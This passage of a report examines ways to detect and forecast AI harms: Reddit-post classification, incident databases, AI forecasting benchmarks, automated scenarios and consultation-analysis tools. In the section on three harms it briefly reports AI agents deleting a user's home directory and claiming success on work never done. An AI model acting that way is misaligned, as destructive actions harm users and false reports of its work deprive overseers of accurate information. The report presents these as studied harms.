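In October 2026, researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh described a system that could help fill this gap, in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. It reads posts from Reddit, a site divided into many thousands of forums on particular topics. To choose the forums, the researchers sampled posts from May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They then collected 5.7 million posts that people had written there between January 2025 and June 2026. A small Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, sorted them in four steps:

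1. **Filtering:** The model decides whether each post describes a harm from AI, including serious distress about a possible harm. About 575,000 posts passed.
2. **Coding:** For each of these, the model records details such as who suffered the harm, who was using the AI and how serious the author thought it was. It then writes a short summary.
3. **Building categories:** The model extracts concepts from the summaries, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merges similar ones until about 43,000 remain. It arranges the 20,000 most common into a hierarchy, without an existing list of AI harms to start from.
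4. **Assigning:** The model goes back to each full post and attaches every category that fits.

The whole process cost $3,515 in computing and produced 12 broad categories of harm with 47 subcategories. The researchers compared these with a list of 24 AI risks that a team at MIT had drawn from expert literature. The researchers' categories fully covered 13 of the 24 risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralisation of power. They also contained harms absent from the MIT list, such as grief over discontinued AI companions.

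The third step is an odd choice for a system meant to find new harms. A harm that has just begun will be rare, so its concept is likely to be among the 23,000 not given to the model when it builds the hierarchy, unless an earlier step merged it into a broader one. The choice of forums also affects the trends. A forum chosen because it had many AI complaints in mid-2026 probably had fewer in early 2025, so the data would show some growth even if complaints across Reddit had been flat.

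### How accurate the sorting is

Two researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, 50 it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 described an AI harm, a precision of 0.70. One of the rejected posts also did, so the filter had accepted 35 of the 36 harm posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

That recall is too high for the full dataset, in which the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of the 5.2 million rejected posts describes a harm, the filter missed about 104,000 harm posts and found about 402,000, for a recall of roughly 0.80. The one-in-50 rate is based on a single miss, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 1.

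Missing a fifth of the posts would hardly matter if the misses were random, because a harm worth finding usually produces many complaints. It would matter more if the filter tended to reject a particular kind of complaint. The researchers told it to exclude posts that do not explicitly mention an AI tool. This removes many complaints about ordinary software, but also complaints from people who do not know that AI was involved.

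The categories are harder to check because some posts are too vague to have one correct label. In a sample of 60 posts, 89 per cent of the labels were right, but the two checkers had agreed only 72 per cent of the time before they discussed their differences.

### Three harms in the posts

The researchers examined three harms whose share of the posts had grown in different ways. Complaints about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026 as new agent products came out. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others described agents that reported success on work they had never done. Users worried about what agents could do and whether they could tell what an agent had done.

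Complaints about premature adoption of AI at work grew steadily throughout the 18 months. Employees described managers who ordered them to use AI but didn't know its limits, and colleagues who passed on long AI-written documents for others to check. Premature adoption is the closest of the three to structural harm.

About 8,500 posts concerned grief over discontinued AI companions, and they came in bursts. The largest bursts were in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. Some users wrote about the model as they might about a dead friend, while others only missed its tone and wanted the option to keep using it.

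*Move Fast and Mend Things* says that such changes were visible in the data within days, and that the method cuts detection time from months to days. But the researchers analyzed the events up to a year after they happened. The grief case shows that posts can reveal a harm quickly, though OpenAI noticed this one without the system. It briefly brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users protested. Faster detection would have been more useful for the workplace complaints, because no single event drew attention to them.

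### Two databases of AI incidents

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, so the main public databases depend on journalists. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which scans world news automatically. People can also submit reports to the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, where human editors decide what to include.

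The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor processes news. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small OpenAI model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (AI has led to harm), hazards (AI plausibly could lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event.

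| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Who sorts the reports | Language models | Human editors |
| Size | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 |
| Recent growth | About 5,000 since spring 2026 | 148 from May to July 2026 |
| Known gaps and noise | Duplicates; warnings logged as hazards; harms outside the news | Mostly English-language media; depends on what contributors and editors look for |

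The hazard category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contains many entries that do little to help find new harms. The monitor's entries for the first two days of December 2026 include warnings about AI from a Swiss financial regulator, Denmark's central bank, the Greek prime minister and Elon Musk. According to the AI-written explanation of the Musk entry, no AI system had caused harm, but the warning counts as a hazard because the future harm is plausible. These entries are more useful as a record of what public figures worry about.

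Editors keep out more of this noise, but their interests affect what the database contains. Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led to a search of earlier local coverage. The search produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents, which Atherton warns readers not to treat as a measure of how often such incidents happen. Incidents can also take years to appear in the database. Google's earthquake alerts failed in early 2023, but the failure received an entry only in mid-2026. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report. Incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

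Counts from either database are hard to interpret because a rising count can mean that people report more, that they use AI more, or that each use does more harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries for 2024 covered two cases, and those for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from a few composite reports, including one based on user numbers from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the harm itself grew. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), by the team behind the OECD monitor, similarly found that reported incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI news.

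### Why most alarms are false

Real new harms are rare among the thousands of patterns that a system could flag. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor examines 10,000 candidate patterns, of which 10 are real harms. It catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

- true alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, about 4 per cent, are real, although the monitor classifies 98 per cent of the patterns correctly. Making it sensitive enough to catch all 10 real harms would raise the share of real alarms only to just under 5 per cent. Halving the rate of wrong flags to 1 per cent would raise it to about 8 per cent.

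A second check helps much more. If the 209 alarms went through another test with the same error rates, about 8 real harms and 4 false alarms would remain, so two-thirds of the alarms would be true. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models that misread sarcasm in the same way would pass the same false alarms.

The OECD monitor has a milder version of this problem. It keeps between 10 and 30 of the 1,000 AI-related events it receives each day. If it wrongly kept even 2 per cent of the irrelevant ones, it would add about 20 false entries a day, about as many as it now publishes in total.

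### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

A monitor that works well at first can lose accuracy as people's behaviour changes. In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness from how often people typed certain searches. Search frequency was a proxy, an easily observed quantity that analysts use in place of the one they care about. Flu Trends produced its estimates at least a week before the official figures, which came from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers.

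*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two failures of the system. In 2009, it missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic in the United States. In the winter of 2012–13, it placed the peak three weeks too late and greatly overestimated its size, at one point giving more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

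How large Google Flu Trends' errors look depends on what they are compared with. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) checked both Google's estimates and the incomplete official figures that health agencies had at the time against the final official figures. In 2012–13, Google's typical error across US regions was about 2.4 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.4 for the early official figures. In the other seasons, the typical errors were about 0.6 and 0.4.

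Google's repeated changes to its search engine are probably part of the explanation. It began suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could increase flu searches even when flu cases didn't rise. Heavy press coverage of a bad season may have had the same effect. The number of posts about AI harms could similarly change when the harms themselves don't. A forum may ban complaints about a product, or thousands of people may learn a new word for an old annoyance from a popular post. Complaints could also fall while the harm grows, for instance if people start describing their problems to a chatbot instead of posting on a forum.

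Flu Trends could have been repaired by adjusting its estimates with recent official figures. When Kandula and Shaman did this, the error fell by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13, and the result was more accurate than the early official figures alone. But a newly discovered harm has no official count to compare with, so nobody can tell from the posts alone whether they still reflect how common the harm is. Someone would first have to measure the harm directly, perhaps with a small survey repeated every few months.

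### AI-written posts

Posts can also mislead because no person wrote them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* acknowledges that social media contains more and more AI-generated content. Its filter looks for descriptions of AI harm, which a language model can easily write.

Some people already have reasons to do this. Atherton lists reports that accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns aimed at American debates on AI policy, and that Facebook pages run from Bangladesh shared AI-generated images opposing data centres. A third report concerns a tool, purportedly backed by the tobacco company Philip Morris, that generated responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules. This is the same problem as in the first section, except that a monitor of AI harms would be flooded instead of a public agency.

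A surge in reports is easy to fake when a harm normally gets few of them. The grief category averaged about 110 posts a week, so a campaign that added a few hundred fake posts would look like a sudden crisis. A company could run such a campaign to damage a competitor, or to hide complaints about its own product among implausible ones. Analysts can make this harder by checking whether a complaint comes from long-established accounts and also appears outside Reddit, such as in calls to a helpline.

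### Scouting, followed by human investigation

The researchers reply to many of these doubts by claiming less for the system. They call their taxonomy a "scalable scouting tool" that should direct people to where closer study is worthwhile, and they do not treat posts as proof that a harm occurred. On this view, 200 false alarms are tolerable. In the illustrative example, investigators who follow up 209 alarms find 9 of the 10 harms with about a fiftieth of the work of examining all 10,000 patterns. At two days per alarm, that would still occupy nearly two people for a year. Governments would create further problems if they acted on alarms that nobody had checked.

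Drug safety offers some evidence on whether scouting for new harms is useful, because regulators there also need to find unexpected harms after a product is on sale. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that official reports missed between 78 and 99 per cent of side effects in France from 1997 to 2002. Even so, WEB-RADR, a prominent study of social media as a source, advised against using it for broad searches for new side effects at the expense of other work, though it saw value in neglected areas, such as the effects of drugs during pregnancy. A later review, *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, argues that WEB-RADR's reliance on crude text matching severely weakens its negative conclusion. Language models interpret text much better than that, so the advice may be out of date, but they still cannot find side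 effects that patients never mention.

### Harms that nobody complains about

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and its entry in an incident database: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. As an invented illustration, if half of the remaining harms were lost at each step, one in 64 would reach the database. Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely to get there. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

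News and user reports can miss AI's effects on jobs. Graduates cannot know that a firm used AI instead of hiring them, so they have nothing specific to post about. Only 5 of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026 concerned economic harms. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 57 labour-related incidents among 721 in the same database. The OECD monitor had 600 US incidents that affected workers, but these were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where strikes and well-known performers attract reporters.

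Reddit posts miss different kinds of harm. Over 70 per cent of the harm posts are about something that happened to the poster. People write about an agent that deleted their files, but hardly anyone writes about a slight loss of influence over the economy. Someone who has adopted a distorted view of reality from a chatbot will not report it, because the view seems true to them. Someone who sends ten AI-written job applications may be pleased with the result and see no harm to report.

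Some slow harms become visible through an event such as a lawsuit. In December 2026 the OECD monitor recorded a lawsuit by parents from eight US states, who allege that Google's Gemini tools in schools are eroding their children's critical thinking. If they are right, the harm had been building for some time before they sued. Researchers could look for such harms before anyone complains, by giving a random sample of pupils the same reasoning test each year, taken without AI, or by sending matched applications through a hiring system. But they would have to suspect a harm before they could test for it, and AI that sorts complaints cannot reveal a harm that nobody has complained about.

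## AI forecasts and scenarios as early warning

Forecasts and scenarios could help people start preparing a response before anyone is hurt, whereas a system that sorts complaints can only find a harm that has already begun. A forecast gives a probability for an event that people can later check, such as a 15 per cent chance that highly exposed occupations will account for over a third of California's unemployment claims in some month of 2027. A scenario describes a possible course of events. It needs no probability, because it is meant to raise possibilities that nobody has thought to ask about. In one scenario, firms stop hiring junior staff, students avoid the subjects that used to lead to those jobs, and ten years later too few experienced people are left to check the AI's work.

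Forethought proposes an AI tool for forecasting and another for scenario planning. Forecasts on demand would estimate what will probably happen, and automated scenario planning would explore what might happen. A third tool, automated analysis of public information, would help people understand what is happening now, so it is closer to detection.

### How an AI forecasting system works

Suppose an education minister asks whether AI will make it harder for graduates to find work. Nobody could check the answer, because "harder" might mean lower pay, a longer search or worse jobs. The system therefore first turns the question into one with a definite answer, such as whether the official unemployment rate for recent graduates will exceed 8 per cent in any month before the end of 2027. In Forethought's design, the system would try several versions of the question, select a few, perhaps with the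 user's help, and explain how their answers might differ from what the user had in mind.

The system then looks for a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. If graduate unemployment has risen that much in 3 of the past 30 years, it might start from 10 per cent. Next it searches for evidence that this time is different, such as employers' hiring plans, and adjusts the figure. The system often combines separate estimates from several models. If five estimates were 8, 12, 14, 15 and 40 per cent, the median would be 14 per cent, and the 40 per cent estimate would have little effect on it.

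Cassi AI's forecaster works similarly. In July 2026 it was the top AI system on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before producing the final forecast.

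Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do a week of a skilled forecaster's research in half an hour. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. Its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up a base rate for almost every step. De Neufville also lists weaknesses of AI forecasters, including overconfidence and missed connections, but notes that human forecasters share them.

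### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Invented question | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
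|---|---|---|---|
| A | Happened | 70%: 0.3² = 0.09 | 95%: 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| B | Did not happen | 20%: 0.2² = 0.04 | 5%: 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| C | Did not happen | 40%: 0.4² = 0.16 | 90%: 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Brier score | | 0.097 | 0.272 |

The bold forecaster did better on two of the three questions than a forecaster who always said 50 per cent, but scored worse overall because of one confident mistake.

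ForecastBench also reports accuracy on a scale where higher is better. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always says 50 per cent would score 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). These values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which would give the cautious forecaster 68.9.

Brier scores are less useful for judging warnings about rare disasters. Suppose each of many harms has a 2 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly says 2 per cent every time can expect a score of 0.0196, and one who always says 0 per cent can expect 0.0200. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would take about 800 such questions, even though only the first ever gives a warning.

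### AI against expert forecasters

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good forecasting records. In October 2025, superforecasters were clearly ahead on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. In October, Harford put the best specialised AI systems at 68.8, the typical superforecaster at 68.9, ordinary people at an average of 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning at just over 61.

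ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about regularly published figures, such as economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from forecasting websites and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions, though the lead was too small to rule out luck.

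The forecasting website Metaculus provides a second comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The score compares how much probability each team gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 in summer 2026, a difference of about 0.3 per cent. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, scoring −12.08.

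Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares current AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Some early signs of parity also faded. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list, but only one was still there in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

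The Metaculus result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and they can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports that the bots had already come within 1.25 points of the professionals in the spring tournament. Two close seasons in a row make it unlikely that the bots' improvement was due to chance.

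Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more for early warning, is that AI systems can see the current market price on market questions, and that price already combines many people's forecasts. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten those prices by August 2026, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The finding therefore does not show that people are better, but it leaves open how well AI would do without a price to start from. A slow social harm that few people have noticed is unlikely to have a market, because markets exist for questions that traders already care about, such as interest rates.

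### Why slow harms are harder to forecast

Most of these results concern events a few weeks or months away. In the spring Metaculus tournament, for example, questions opened from January to April and resolved by May. Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast the state of the labour market, or people's influence over government, ten years ahead.

Forethought concedes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions. A system can count how often unemployment has risen by two points in a year, but there are no past cases of a society gradually losing influence to AI. Language models also often fail to detect that a question is unlike anything in their training data, so they may answer it as confidently as they would answer one about next month's petrol price.

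AI progress has been particularly hard to predict. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events that a good forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance should happen about one time in twenty. Repeated underestimates would be more worrying, because people planning for harms from AI would have less time than they expected. Some experts, however, doubt that there is a special problem with AI forecasts.

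Forecasting earlier signs of the same harm can help avoid the long wait. A government could ask whether the shortfall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI will exceed 25 per cent by mid-2027, up from 19 per cent in June 2026, rather than whether AI will close off professional careers by 2035. Forecasters could build a track record on such questions within a few years. That record would show whether they can predict the shortfall, but a separate argument would still be needed to link the shortfall to closed careers.

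### Scenarios on demand

Scenario planning usually takes workshops and a lot of experts' time. In Forethought's automated version, a user describes a situation and a possible intervention, such as a tax on replacing junior staff with AI. The system identifies the main actors, perhaps large employers, universities and the finance ministry, and AI models play each of them. Another model acts as "game master" and decides what results from their choices. The system runs the exercise hundreds of times, then reports the most common outcomes and the points where events could have gone differently.

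Such scenarios are hard to judge because, as Forethought notes, nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers can test the method on past events by using models whose training data stops at an earlier date, or compare its near-term results with ordinary forecasts. Neither test can fully show whether the scenarios reflect how the world works or are only coherent stories.

Running the exercise more often does not solve this. If the tax prevents the harm in 240 of 300 runs, that does not mean it is 80 per cent likely to succeed, because the same game master decided every outcome. If it assumes that employers comply with new taxes within months, when they really spend years avoiding them, all 300 runs will contain the same error.

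Forethought's third tool, the automated analysis of public information, could help people check companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. A reader could click on such a claim to see evidence from the company's accounts, past hiring and earlier statements, along with other possible explanations for the layoffs. But the important facts may be private, and companies that expect this scrutiny might publish more selectively. Forethought also warns that plausible theories are easy to produce, and public information may not be enough to tell which is right.

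Automating scenarios may also make them less valuable. Harford argues that scenario planning is useful partly because experts and decision-makers have to think through the possibilities together, much as writing an essay teaches the writer something that reading one does not. An official who has spent a day working out what the government would do if junior hiring collapsed is probably better prepared than one who has been sent 300 scenarios.

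### AI agents for breadth, experts for judgement

Scenarios can still be useful if they bring up harms people would otherwise miss. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) tested whether AI could do this for four products: a companion chatbot, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

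They used a planning method called the Futures Wheel. Participants start with the product and ask what would happen if people used it, then ask what each answer would lead to. In the third round they look for effects on society as a whole. Six AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, did this separately. The researchers gave each one a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because in an early trial without these attitudes over 90 per cent of the results were negative. Language models then picked out the harmful consequences and removed duplicates.

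The team ran the process 30 times for each product. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which were reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the same exercise individually, and some of them could ask an AI for suggestions.

Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning that the effects could spread widely through society. Two groups, experts and members of the public, had also listed risks for three of the products without using AI. In five of these six lists, between 12 and 50 per cent of the risks were systemic, while in the experts' list for the assisted-dying app, all of them were. People who could ask for AI suggestions listed more risks, but most of those were not systemic either. Raters generally considered the risks people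 listed more likely to happen than the agents' risks.

Seven senior specialists also reviewed the risks the agents had produced for the three less mature products and judged about 75 per cent to be systemic. They rejected some risks, such as data breaches, because these applied to any AI product, and others because the product could not plausibly cause them. One specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. The specialists added 19 risks, including that a child might tell the toy about being abused and no adult would find out. They also raised electronic waste, whereas the agents had produced no environmental risks.

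These ratings measure how convincing a risk sounds, not whether it will happen. The researchers had given the agents a definition of a systemic consequence and told them to produce one, so some of the 93 per cent may reflect the wording of those instructions. The raters were also probably too generous. They gave the griefbot risks an average likelihood of 3.57 out of 5, although one was that the "legal and moral frameworks governing personal identity collapse".

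Companion chatbots allow a rough check of the predictions against real events, because many people already use them. The paper lists 21 representative risks that the agents produced for these chatbots, including weaker social skills and overloaded mental health services. None of the 21 is grief over a discontinued companion, which Google's system found in Reddit posts. Two of the human specialists did predict similar grief over discontinued toys, though they may have known about the reaction to the retirement of GPT-4o.

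Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents to widen the list of risks and people to judge it. Some of the specialists found it easier to criticise a list than to write one from scratch, which supports this division of work. But a regulator considering 50 products could receive about 2,000 risks, most of which may never happen, and could use only as many of these warnings as experts had time to review.

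### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can look wrong afterwards because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster warns of ten harms, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts. Governments act on five of the warnings and prevent all five harms. They ignore the other five, and four of those harms happen. The forecaster was right about the danger every time, but the Brier score is poor:

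- **Five heeded warnings:** 0.8² = 0.64 each
- **Four ignored warnings where the harm happened:** 0.2² = 0.04 each
- **One ignored warning where it did not:** 0.64
- **Average:** (3.20 + 0.16 + 0.64) / 10 = 0.40

A forecaster who always said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. No one can tell the five successful warnings from false alarms by looking only at the results.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make this worse. Suppose a harm is 80 per cent likely if the government doesn't act and 10 per cent likely if it does, and the chance of the government acting equals the probability the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 80 per cent, the harm happens only 24 per cent of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80%), and the forecast looks far too high. The only accurate forecast is about 47 per cent, but the government acts less often in response to it, so the harm happens almost twice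 as often as after a forecast of 80 per cent.

Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two forecasts, an 80 per cent chance of harm if the government does not act and a 10 per cent chance if it does. Once the government has decided, only the forecast that matches its decision is scored. In the example with ten harms, the average Brier score would improve from 0.40 to 0.085. Prediction markets do something similar with conditional bets, which Alexander notes they have to refund if the condition is not met.

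However, nobody can then check the 80 per cent figure for the five harms that governments prevented. A forecaster who exaggerated those dangers would get the same score as one who described them correctly. The ignored warnings give some indication of the forecaster's honesty and skill, but they may be a poor guide if governments act mainly on the most convincing warnings.

AI forecasters also have less of a track record on conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander believed AI had improved but was still behind the best human forecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether a measure works. Governments tend to act when a problem already looks serious, so harm may be more common where they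 act, even if the action helps.

To study this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. Governments cannot replay a year, but they can sometimes compare a state that acted on a warning with a similar neighbour that did not. The neighbour's experience gives some idea of what the first state avoided. This works less well for harms that cross borders, and it is impossible when every state heeds the warning.

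## AI in the analysis of policy

Once a government knows about a harm, policy analysts work out the options for responding and what each would do. Suppose a ministry wants to respond to the shortfall in young people's employment found in the payroll records. It could subsidise junior wages, tax firms that replace junior staff with AI, pay for retraining, or wait. Its analysts would gather evidence on similar measures, summarise what employers and graduates say about them, estimate the effect of each option and judge which is best.

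AI speeds up some of these four tasks much more than others. The forecasting systems described earlier already gather evidence very quickly. The UK government has used real consultations to test a tool that summarises what people say.

### Sorting the responses to a consultation

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample of the responses, agree on a list of themes, then read everything and record which themes each response contains. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to do most of this work. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe its first test on a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult works in two stages:

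1. **Generating themes:** The tool groups all the answers to a question by topic and proposes a list of themes. Four Scottish officials revised the lists over several rounds.
2. **Mapping themes:** A language model reads each answer and ticks the themes it contains. Six reviewers divided up the answers, looked at the ticks and corrected them.

The reviewers changed nothing in 60 per cent of the answers. Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer thinks it contains A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The average across all answers was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation that compared two human reviewers' choices, the F1 score was 0.81 and the reviewers picked identical themes 62 per cent of the time.

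Consult's coding therefore seems to differ from a person's only slightly more than another person's would. But the Scottish reviewers started from Consult's ticks, and a reviewer with hundreds of answers to check may leave a doubtful tick alone, so the true agreement could be lower. A fairer test would have people code the same answers without seeing Consult's ticks.

The errors had little effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more to officials than the exact counts. Themes moved by about one place or less on average, and a minister who read only the top of the list would usually have got the right impression. But on one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, while the reviewers' corrections put B first with 329 and A second with 250. On four of the six questions, a single theme moved by four or five places.

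Consult was much worse than the reviewers at noticing when an answer did not fit the list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". The reviewers were partly responsible for the gap. They later found that most of the "missing" themes had been on Consult's original long list before it was shortened, and they sometimes chose "Other" because they had overlooked an existing theme. Still, the weakness matters in a tool meant to help with correction, because a new kind of harm is likely to appear first in answers that fit no theme.

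### How much time Consult saves

Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer. At that rate, one person would need about 640 hours, or 85 working days, to check 100,000 answers. The actual time would be somewhat longer because a few long answers take much more time than the median. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would take less than a day. The reviewers wanted to move towards sampling but did not yet trust the mapping enough.

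Agreeing on the themes was slower. Makinson and colleagues found the process so demanding that it "would not be sustainable for future consultations". Officials had to keep track of several versions of each document and feared making mistakes they could not fix later. Afterwards, they thought they should have changed less. Drawing up themes by hand is also hard work. The evaluation did not time a team doing the whole job without AI, so it does not show how much time the tool saved overall. The government estimates that AI could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million, Computer Weekly reported.

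Consult also counts each response equally, so a large number of AI-written comments would distort the ranking even if the tool sorted them all correctly. Officials can reduce this effect by treating a consultation as one source among several. In the Scottish case, the government also drew on a group of outside experts and wider meetings, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

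### Simulated survey respondents

Consultations miss everyone who doesn't reply. A graduate who has been looking for work for a year, for example, may never hear about a ministry's consultation. One possible remedy is to have a language model answer as such a person would, which takes minutes and is far cheaper than a survey.

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared models' answers with US opinion polls. The answers poorly matched the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

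Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT imitate respondents to a large US election survey. Its average answers were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from person to person. If half of the public rates a policy at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 has the right average, but a government that relied on it would miss the strong opposition. The results also changed with small differences in the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt produced different answers three months later.

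Richer information about each person helps a model simulate their answers. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The simulated people matched the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Accuracy also differed less between racial and political groups than when the model had only a demographic description. Somebody must first find and interview the people, including those who are hard to reach, but researchers can then put many new questions to the simulation.

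These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Structural harm poses a harder problem, because people's opinions change with their circumstances. An interview from 2024 is weak evidence of how someone would feel about a tax on AI after two years without work, and a ministry could check the simulated answer only by asking real people.

### Estimating what a policy would do

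To choose between a wage subsidy and a tax, a ministry needs to estimate what each would change. The UK government set up the AI Economics Institute in 2026 to study questions like this. In its prospectus, the institute warns that existing models of AI's economic effects tend to rest on untested assumptions, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and how readily workers move to other jobs, and that the results can be highly sensitive to those assumptions (AI Economics Institute, 2026).

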